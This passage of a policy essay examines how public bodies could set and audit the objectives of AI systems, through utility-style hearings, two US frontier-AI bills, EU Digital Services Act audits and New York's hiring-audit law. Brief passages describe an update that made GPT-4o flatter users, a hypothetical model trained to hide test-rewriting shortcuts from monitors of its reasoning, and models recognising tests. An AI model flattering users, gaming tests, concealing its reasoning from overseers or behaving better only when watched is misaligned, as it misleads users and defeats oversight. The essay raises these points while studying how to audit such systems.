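Gilbert and colleagues would extend public approval to designers. In safety-critical fields, they want public authorities to be able to certify algorithm designers' skills, as they can for civil engineers, and agencies such as the Department of Transportation to guide the main design criteria. A certified engineer might refuse to sign off a dangerous controller, but certification would not establish what $w$ should be, so the agency's guidance matters more here than the credential.

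A redesign order comes after release, when the authority has evidence of what the system does. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. The EU's actions against TikTok and Meta are testing, on a larger scale, what regulators can make platforms change. Redesign orders let companies experiment freely until something goes wrong, which is tolerable for a film site but much less so for a power grid.

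### Setting the pedestrian's weight at a public hearing

An authority with these powers still needs a fair way to use them. American states have used one procedure for more than a century, in the commissions that regulate the prices and service of electricity, gas and water companies.

The details vary by state, but a company that wants to raise its prices usually files a proposal with supporting evidence. The commission announces the case and holds hearings. Outside parties, such as a consumer advocate or a group of factory owners, can apply to *intervene*, which gives them the right to demand documents from the company, present their own experts and cross-examine the company's. The commission then issues a written decision based on the evidence, and a party that loses can appeal to a court.

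Suppose a statute required a city's transport commission to make signals "safe and fair to everyone who uses the street". The traffic department proposes a $w$ of 0.4. At that weight, plan P totals 36,000 weighted seconds an hour and plan Q totals 38,000. The department wants plan P because its total is lower, though it makes pedestrians wait 80 seconds.

A pedestrians' association intervenes and obtains the department's records. Its expert testifies that many people give up after a minute and cross against the light. A drivers' association intervenes too, and objects that the department has counted each car as one person when the average car carries 1.3. This is a good point. It raises the drivers' total to 26,000 seconds under plan P and 39,000 under plan Q, so plan Q now costs less only when

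$$39{,}000 + 20{,}000w < 26{,}000 + 40{,}000w$$

which means $w > 0.65$, up from 0.5. The engineers could have done this sum at their desks, but they had no opponent with a reason to make them do it.

The commission decides that a second should count the same for everyone, whether they are walking or in a car, and that pedestrians should wait no more than 60 seconds on average. Plan Q wins because it has the lower total, 59,000 seconds against 66,000, and meets the cap. The commission has to explain in its decision why it rejected the department's weight of 0.4 and how it dealt with the drivers' evidence.

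If the drivers appeal, the judges will review whether the commission stayed within its statute, considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons, not whether 1 is the correct weight. If the commission had adopted 0.4 without mentioning the people crossing against the light, a court might well have sent the case back. The procedure combines authorisation with much of what Bovens means by accountability, and it leaves the final judgement about $w$ to an identifiable public body.

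It also has drawbacks. A price case can take most of a year, so a city would hold one hearing for all its junctions and let engineers apply the result. Intervening requires lawyers and experts, whom drivers' associations can afford more easily than people who walk to work. Some states reduce the imbalance with a publicly funded consumer advocate, and California can make utilities reimburse intervenors who contribute substantially to a decision.

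Applying the model to a private video app would be harder. Utility commissions traditionally regulate companies whose customers have no other supplier, and an American commission that dictated a feed's objective would face a free-speech challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave, a description that reasonably fits a recommender trained on minutes watched.

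### Public ownership and works councils

A public owner can change a system's objective without a hearing, by telling its own staff to rewrite the reward function. A city council can do this with the junction's controller. A national government could also fund a chatbot with no advertising revenue to protect. Switzerland has partly done this. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, along with details of how they trained it. However, researchers made the training choices without voters' approval.

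Public owners can also misuse software for years. Australia's welfare agency ran Robodebt, which averaged people's annual income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight and then demanded money back. The method was unlawful, but the government used it to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people before abandoning it in 2019. Robodebt involved no RL, but it shows that officials' accountability to voters through ministers can fail even when a public agency runs the system, and that this agency should not be the only body that reviews it.

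German workers have a narrower right that is easier to enforce. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair can make a binding decision.

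A warehouse employer might want to use an RL system to assign tasks, with a reward for parcels packed per hour. Because the system would record how fast each person works, the works council could withhold agreement until the employer capped the pace or stopped using individual speeds in the reward. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. The video app's mini-public had no comparable rights.

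A works council's right applies only where the employer can monitor staff through the system, and monitoring is only sometimes related to the system's objective. In 2024 a works council tried to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. A Hamburg court rejected the attempt because the company could not see what staff did there. Works councils also represent only employees, so a council at the video app's German office could bargain over software that times the moderators but not over the parts of the app that keep teenagers awake.

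### Two American bills

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates objected strongly, and Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the text, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

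Both texts concern catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in which body can act and what it must prove first.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department and must show independence from the industry | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
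| Blocking a model | Commerce can issue an order, which a court may review later | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Court's approach | Can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question without deference to Commerce |
| Future standards | Commerce writes and updates them | Congress would have to pass a new law |
| Status | Pending in House committees, according to LegiScan | Leaked draft; Anthropic has promised revisions |

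Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model on a preliminary judgement that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this in an emergency. The first order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model stopped after that, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would also have to show there that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

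This resembles the utility commission's procedure, but at emergency speed. Its large omission is that outside parties have no right to take part equivalent to the developer's right to a hearing. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and notify Congress, so the public would at least learn what had happened.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm its developer, its users and the public, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

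There is a case for making the government go to court first. A government that can switch off a company's main product on its own judgement can also threaten to do so for political reasons, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of a "capricious" executive. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's. But the FRONTIER Act already limits arbitrary orders through deadlines, written findings and court review. When a model might help someone release a pathogen next week, it seems reasonable to let the government act first and defend its decision afterwards.

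Neither bill would give the public much influence over ordinary objectives. The FRONTIER Act counts casualties only from a single incident involving, for example, weapons, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. If a chatbot learned to flatter people and encouraged 60 of them to harm themselves in separate conversations, the harm would not count. The bill lets an emergency order describe corrective action, which might include retraining a model with a different reward, but only to remove an imminent catastrophic risk.

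It would also have evaluators make a value judgement, which goes well beyond checking a company's promises. They would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Congress would authorise this comparison, but licensed private organisations would judge how much benefit justifies how much risk of mass death, under rules that Commerce writes.

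Both texts would override state rules on frontier AI, including the audits Illinois plans to begin in 2028. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect children from AI, so a state could probably still limit what the video app does to teenagers at midnight.

### Capture, expertise and delay

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI companies have good reason to try. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed American state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills mirroring industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed. Lobbying could explain this, or legislators may have preferred rules they knew companies could follow.

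The same openness lets critics take part. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving its first draft. Anthropic's critics also won a promise of changes within days, but only because someone leaked the text.

Evaluators can be captured too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that without licensing they would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with licences that the Commerce Department can revoke and yearly reports to Congress on evaluators' independence. But it also weakens licensed evaluators' incentive to audit rigorously by protecting them from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

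Lack of expertise is a more serious problem for licensing than for choosing $w$. A commission can learn enough about a junction from rival experts in a few days. Judging a frontier model requires specialists, who are scarce, and Rost warns that oversight weakens when officials cannot evaluate a system themselves, particularly as some models can detect when they are being tested. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the act would produce an unprepared and underpowered office. Relying on existing institutions, as Himmelreich prefers, would therefore require legislators to fund them properly.

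Delay depends partly on how legislators write the rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of fixing technical standards in law. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

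The timetable is also slow. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have to hire an evaluator within a year of the first suitable licence being issued. Engineers could change a reward function dozens of times in that period. A limit on teenagers' late-night viewing, however, would still apply no matter how often the company retrained its recommender.

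## Can an audit reach the objective of a system that keeps learning?

Somebody would still have to check that the company kept to such a limit while its engineers went on retraining the recommender. An auditor of this kind of system has to find out what it is optimised for, and then check whether that is still true six months later.

The best evidence on whether auditors can do this comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), under which outside auditors have examined many of the world's largest recommender systems every year since 2024.

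### What Article 37 asks of an auditor

Article 37 of the DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met its duties under the act and kept to any codes of conduct it has signed. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must open its data and premises to the auditor. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, or issues a disclaimer if there is too little evidence to decide.

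Two pairs of articles matter most for recommenders. Under Articles 27 and 38, a platform must explain the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language, let users choose between any options it offers, and include at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Under Articles 34 and 35, it must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as harm to children or to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

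Articles 27 and 38 do little to help an auditor identify the objective. The imaginary video app could truthfully disclose that it considers what each user has watched, skipped and liked, without mentioning that it is rewarded for minutes watched. According to *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's comparison of the platforms' definitions, TikTok defined its main parameters for its auditor as "broad categories of signals".

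A list of signals also omits their weights. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recounts that after Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016, it gave them five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent posts, and users saw less of both after Facebook reversed it. An auditor who only confirmed that reactions were a main parameter would have missed the problem.

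Articles 34 and 35 go further. They require a platform to consider how the design of its recommender contributes to each risk, and they list adapting the algorithm as one of the remedies. If rewarding the recommender for minutes watched keeps children up at night, the auditor has legal grounds to ask for the reward function and the company's reasons for keeping it.

### What the first auditors did

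Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) counts 17 audits by three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller specialist firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia.

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (June 2025), Holznagel criticised the audit reports on five grounds. One was that auditors skipped duties the European Commission was already investigating. EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG left out six for TikTok, because the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 of the DSA that allows this.

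Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta barred it from giving opinions on what the law meant, so where the act requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, EY used Meta's own definition, 72 hours. The invented chatbot company in the earlier example chose its own pass mark because the law had not set one, whereas EY let Meta define a standard that was already in the law.

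Holznagel also found the testing thin. EY described inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. For systemic risks, auditors mostly checked that the company had followed a procedure. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score its risks, but Holznagel saw no clear sign that EY had formed its own view of those risks.

The last criticism is that some auditors declined to assess the algorithms themselves. In its report on YouTube, EY said it did not offer an opinion or "any form of assurance" on how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and reasonably argues that these risks give auditors more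 reason to examine the algorithms.

Readers cannot take EY's report as assurance about what YouTube's recommender is optimised for. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code, and it gave opinions on particular duties that involve the recommender. The report's disclaimer may be routine, since accounting firms often add one to stop readers from relying on a report for more than it covers.

The Commission's detailed rules are partly to blame, because they require auditors to test algorithms only when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel replies that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given auditors plenty of reasons for doubt, and that auditors may run tests even when they have no doubts.

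FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor could do more under the same rules. FTI gave its conclusions even though the Commission was already investigating X, and Albert found that no other first-round auditor issued a negative opinion on systemic risk. FTI concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but could not produce it. X had also presented its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people purely as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up created risks too.

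This comes much closer to an argument about objectives. But FTI mostly criticised X's assessment of its design rather than the design itself, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that FTI cut back its planned tests of the recommender because it lacked experts to help run them. Neither Albert nor Holznagel says that even this audit established what X's recommender was rewarded for.

### The same duty, tested in different ways

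In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied four of the first reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. They chose three duties that an auditor cannot verify from documents alone. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, admitted limits and conclusion for each duty on each platform.

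| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change their recommender settings | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not confirm that the options worked all year |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported that YouTube separates minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's methods of determining age unexamined, because of a Commission investigation |
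| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested that forbidden keywords block an advert |

None of the checks on sensitive data would catch a system that had learned to reach the same people indirectly. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetic" might still reach many people with diabetes if the system learns who clicks on adverts for sugar-free food.

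Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok fared worse where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received a positive opinion based on a claim without figures. If this were common, platforms would benefit from hiring auditors who investigate less. Four reports by two firms cannot establish that it is, and confidential annexes may describe tests that the public versions omit. But the methods were clearly inconsistent, since EY checked the same duty by looking at recommendations for one client and menus for another.

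Most of the first auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than past accounts. Auditors using it inspect documents, watch staff carry out a procedure, question managers, seek confirmation from outsiders and repeat procedures themselves. These techniques come from financial auditing and suit arrangements that do not change by themselves. Suppose a company requires two signatures for every payment above €10,000. If the auditor sees this rule working in March, it will probably work in April unless someone deliberately changes it.

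A recommender that keeps learning from new data may change its behavior without anyone deciding that it should. KPMG faced this difficulty when it audited TikTok. It found that users' options did alter the recommender, but it could not gather enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to conclude that the options had worked throughout the year.

The platform's own explanations are no substitute for testing. Solarova and colleagues cite research on accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos.

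Solarova and colleagues describe traditional auditing as structurally limited because it captures only a snapshot of a system. That seems true of traditional techniques, but Article 37 does not restrict auditors to them. An auditor who reports once a year could still sample the recommender every week.

### What changed in later rounds

Audit opinions were more favourable in the second round, published in late 2025. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 reports, the share of duties with a positive opinion rises from 72% to 79% and the share with a negative one falls from 11% to 6%. For recommenders, negative opinions fell from between 13% and 25% of the total, depending on the provision, to zero.

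KPMG is a DSA auditor, and these figures count auditors' opinions, so they cannot distinguish better platforms from easier audits. Many platforms had started to describe their main parameters properly, but according to KPMG, many still gave too little detail about how they weight those parameters, and the weighting is closest to the objective.

X replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that followed its industry's guidance and withheld conclusions on matters under investigation. KPMG observed that all the opinions BDO gave on individual duties were positive, sometimes with comments, but that its overall opinion on X was negative because of the number of open investigations. The audit mainly repeated the publicly known fact that the Commission was investigating X.

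Companies are still publishing the third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now measure their child protection against guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a standard that the platforms did not write. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and failed it on protecting minors. FTI had also failed it the year before, so the guidelines do not fully explain the result.

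The scope of the audits is also growing. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists a code of conduct on disinformation among the additions for the third round. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine. This brings its search function under the yearly audits, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

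### When a system changes the evidence against it

Better tests would not be enough if the system had already changed the data an auditor tests it on. The junction with two signal plans shows how this can happen. Plan P makes drivers wait 20 seconds and pedestrians 80, while plan Q makes drivers wait 30 and pedestrians 40. Suppose the city adopts plan P, and over the next year many pedestrians give up and drive, cross somewhere else or stay at home. An auditor then counts the traffic and compares the plans, giving everyone's waiting time equal weight.

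| Pedestrians per hour | Plan P, total seconds | Plan Q, total seconds | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (before) | 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 | 30,000 + 20,000 = 50,000 | Q |
| 250 (half give up) | 20,000 + 20,000 = 40,000 | 30,000 + 10,000 = 40,000 | Tie |
| 200 (300 give up) | 20,000 + 16,000 = 36,000 | 30,000 + 8,000 = 38,000 | P |

With 250 pedestrians left, plan Q costs less only if

$$30{,}000 + 10{,}000w < 20{,}000 + 20{,}000w$$

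which means $w > 1$. Before the change, any $w$ above 0.5 was enough. The new data therefore seem to vindicate the city's choice, although all that has happened is that plan P has driven away the people it treated badly. The counts are honest and the arithmetic is correct.

Similar effects appear on real platforms. TikTok allowed only very short videos for a long time, and Meßmer and Degeling point out that many new videos were still short after it raised the limit, because creators had learned to work that way. Someone who looked only at the later data might conclude that creators simply prefer short videos.

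Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this kind of feedback a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if using it changes what it predicts. Let $\theta$ (theta) stand for a model, $D(\theta)$ for the data the world produces once that model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or error, on a piece of data $z$. Engineers who retrain on the latest data choose the next model by

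$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

They pick whichever model would have done best in the world the previous model created. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure keeps returning the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged in the world it would create. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change only slightly when the model changes, but that stable model may not be optimal.

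Their theorem concerns predictive models, but the definitions also fit signal plans. Plan P is stable if it leaves 200 pedestrians, because it beats plan Q on the data it produces. Plan Q is also stable if it keeps all 500. The city would keep whichever plan it started with, and an auditor who checked only that the controller minimised delay on current data would pass either one.

Looking for the optimal plan would not help the pedestrians either. The total delay is 36,000 seconds under the conditions plan P creates and 50,000 under those plan Q creates. Plan P has the lower total because people who have given up crossing no longer wait. If the city counted each of the 300 missing pedestrians as still waiting 80 seconds, plan P's total would return to 60,000, but it is far from obvious that a lost journey is worth exactly 80 seconds. An auditor can discover that 300 people have stopped crossing.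 Deciding how much that matters is a judgement of the same kind as choosing $w$.

### Flattery and hidden shortcuts in language models

OpenAI met a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. It explained the following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. People often like answers that agree with them, and the added reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, might also have contributed.

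Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results, so it released the update. The live comparison was poorly suited to catching flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked.

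An outside auditor who repeated OpenAI's tests would have passed the update too. An auditor who compared the tests with OpenAI's Model Spec might have noticed that the Spec already barred models from flattering users, but no test checked for flattery. Someone who read the change to the reward could have asked what other behavior rewarding a thumbs up would encourage.

A misplaced penalty could mislead an auditor in another way. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer wanted to discourage shortcuts, such as rewriting a test instead of fixing the program that fails it, but accidentally penalised the written reasoning.

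The penalty would tend to train the model not to write about shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them. An auditor who read only the reasoning might then report a large improvement. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare what the model wrote with what it did, or find the misplaced penalty in the training records.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them, and behave better than they would in ordinary use.

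### What a better-equipped auditor could do

Auditors can address much of the difficulty that continued learning creates. Solarova and colleagues want them to use test accounts, as some researchers and journalists already do. To find out whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, an auditor would create accounts aged 14 to 17 and accounts aged 18 to 25 with the same interests, such as gaming or fitness. Software would operate each account for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would then count the adverts that matched the account's interests. Because the process is automated, the auditor could repeat it after every large update.

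However, their rule for interpreting the results is weak. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts saw significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults' accounts. In a small test, a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the auditor could condemn a platform that had obeyed the law. A better test would compare two groups of minors, one with a history of gaming and the other of fitness, while they watched the same videos. If the gaming group saw more gaming adverts than the fitness group, the platform would probably be using their histories.

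Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to build the software separately for each platform, that scripted accounts do not behave much like people, and that other researchers often fail to reproduce the results. Before the first DSA audits, Meßmer and Degeling suggested turning each vague risk into a specific scenario, such as a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed fills with posts about self-harm. An auditor could then measure the same scenario every year and on several platforms, which would help with consistency.

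Test accounts reveal what a system does but often leave its objective uncertain. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An outside auditor could struggle to tell whether the video app rewards minutes watched or completed videos, at least until creators began to upload longer videos.

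To tell such rewards apart, an auditor needs training records, including each version of the reward function and the dates engineers changed it. The DSA already entitles auditors to this kind of material because, as Holznagel notes, the duty to give access to relevant data extends to algorithmic systems.

Where engineers do part of the optimising by hand, the auditor should also examine which changes they kept. Suppose the video app ran 200 experiments last year, and in 40 of them minutes watched and users' reported satisfaction moved in opposite directions. If managers kept the version with more minutes in 35 of those 40, the app's objective in practice is minutes watched, even if its Reward Report states a different one.

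The highest assurance levels described earlier depend on continuous checks, which deal with systems that drift between audits. An auditor could run a fixed set of scenarios every night and investigate any change in the results. The developer should never see these scenarios, because training the model on them would raise its score without necessarily improving anything else.

The best tool for exogenous feedback is a control group. A city could run plan Q at a random selection of its junctions and plan P at the rest. If pedestrian numbers fell only where plan P was running, the auditor would know that the plan had caused the drop. The comparison would have to last for months, because people who have started driving to work don't go back to walking as soon as the plan changes.

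### What would remain difficult for any auditor

Most of the failures in the DSA reports come from how the audits were done, and the Commission could correct many of them without new legislation. It could tell auditors to stop skipping duties that are under investigation, define the terms that platforms now define for themselves, and amend its audit rules to require tests of every large recommender. Auditing firms could hire more engineers. These early audits were rather timid, so they don't show that auditors can never examine an algorithm.

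A control group would miss much of a recommender's effect on which videos get made. The video app could keep 1% of its users on an older recommender, which would show how the new one affects an individual's viewing. But creators would adapt their videos to the recommender used by the other 99%, and the control group would see many of those videos too. To measure that change, the company would have to leave a whole country or language community on the old system, and even then videos and fashions would spread in from outside. For an app that nearly everyone in the world uses, there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

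Such an experiment also makes some people worse off, at least for a while. Under plan P, pedestrians at the chosen junctions would wait twice as long as their neighbours. An auditing firm has no authority to impose this wait, and a company may not want to know the result. The experiment also has to begin before the system has changed its surroundings, so an auditor who arrives a year after launch cannot recreate the comparison.

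## Do audits and enforcement change what systems pursue?

Even a timely, well-run audit changes a system only if someone acts on the report. The best evidence on what happens after an audit comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which researchers have studied more closely than any other audit mandate for algorithms. Since July 2023, the law has covered software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Most of these tools only predict how well a candidate suits a job, so they are not RL systems. But the law has the main parts of an audit regime, including mandatory independent audits, published results and enforcement by a city department.

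### New York's hiring audits

Once a year, an employer that uses such a tool must have it audited, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of this group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that the tool selects}}$$

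If a hiring tool puts forward 50% of men and 42.5% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. An auditor can calculate this ratio without learning what the tool selects for. A résumé ranker that favours people who resemble past employees could have the same 0.85 ratio as one that favours people likely to stay for years.

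In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Wright and colleagues could not say that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because it applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. Suppose two hospitals rank nurses with the same software. The hospital that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while the one that weighs the score and the interview equally doesn't, and an applicant cannot tell which hospital does which.

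Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and nobody has a formal way to challenge that decision. An employer with no report on its website may not use the software the law covers, may have decided that it is exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Researchers who count the compliant employers therefore cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

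For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts to find out how this happened. They report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts the duty on employers, but the companies that build the tools usually hold the records an auditor needs, and many of those companies are outside the city's jurisdiction.

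The published audits also have problems. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024. Many used "test data" in questionable ways or combined figures without explaining how, and applicants' sex or race was often missing.

Missing data can hide that a tool fails the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. In an invented example, a tool selects 200 of the 400 applicants known to be men and 170 of the 400 known to be women, a ratio of 0.85. It also selects 60 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If half of those 200 were women and the tool selected only 10 of them, it actually selected 250 of 500 men and 180 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the real tools could fail the rule once applicants with missing data are counted.

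Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes another explanation, that employers post good results and withhold bad ones. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. Publishing evidence of discrimination could cost far more in court, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against it.

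Employers that stayed silent were also unlikely to attract attention. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had earlier heard of no complaints, but that no longer looks like a sign that applicants were content.

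Enforcement may be the easiest of these failures to fix. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The city could also improve publication by keeping a central register of audits. Employers' discretion over scope did more damage, because the department cannot tell which reports are missing unless it knows which employers the law covers.

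But even if all of this had worked, the law would not necessarily have changed any tool. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require anyone to repair a biased tool or stop using it. An employer whose auditor found a ratio of 0.6 only had to publish it. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid unfair employers and that bad publicity would push employers to fix or drop biased tools.

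The law may have had some indirect effect. In most of the interviews Groves and colleagues conducted, auditors brought up the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that their clients needed them to address. Vendors may therefore have adjusted their tools to reach 0.8, a threshold that isn't in the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to see.

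### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has much stronger powers than New York's department, which received no power to investigate under Local Law 144. Under the DSA, the Commission can obtain a platform's internal documents and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings on designs that keep people watching.

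| | TikTok: addictive design | Meta: addictive design | TikTok: "For You" feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings opened | 19 February 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 19 February 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | 6 February 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| Time between them | Almost 24 months | Almost 26 months | Over 32 months |
| Change sought in the recommender | "Adapting" it, with no detail | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Rely on what users say they want, not on how long they watch |
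| Other changes sought | Disable infinite scroll over time; effective screen-time breaks | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; effective screen-time breaks | The case concerns the recommender alone |

In February, the Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The July case against Instagram and Facebook was similar, but *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* addresses objectives slightly more directly. The Commission accuses Meta of disregarding information about how optimising formats such as reels could lead to excessive use.

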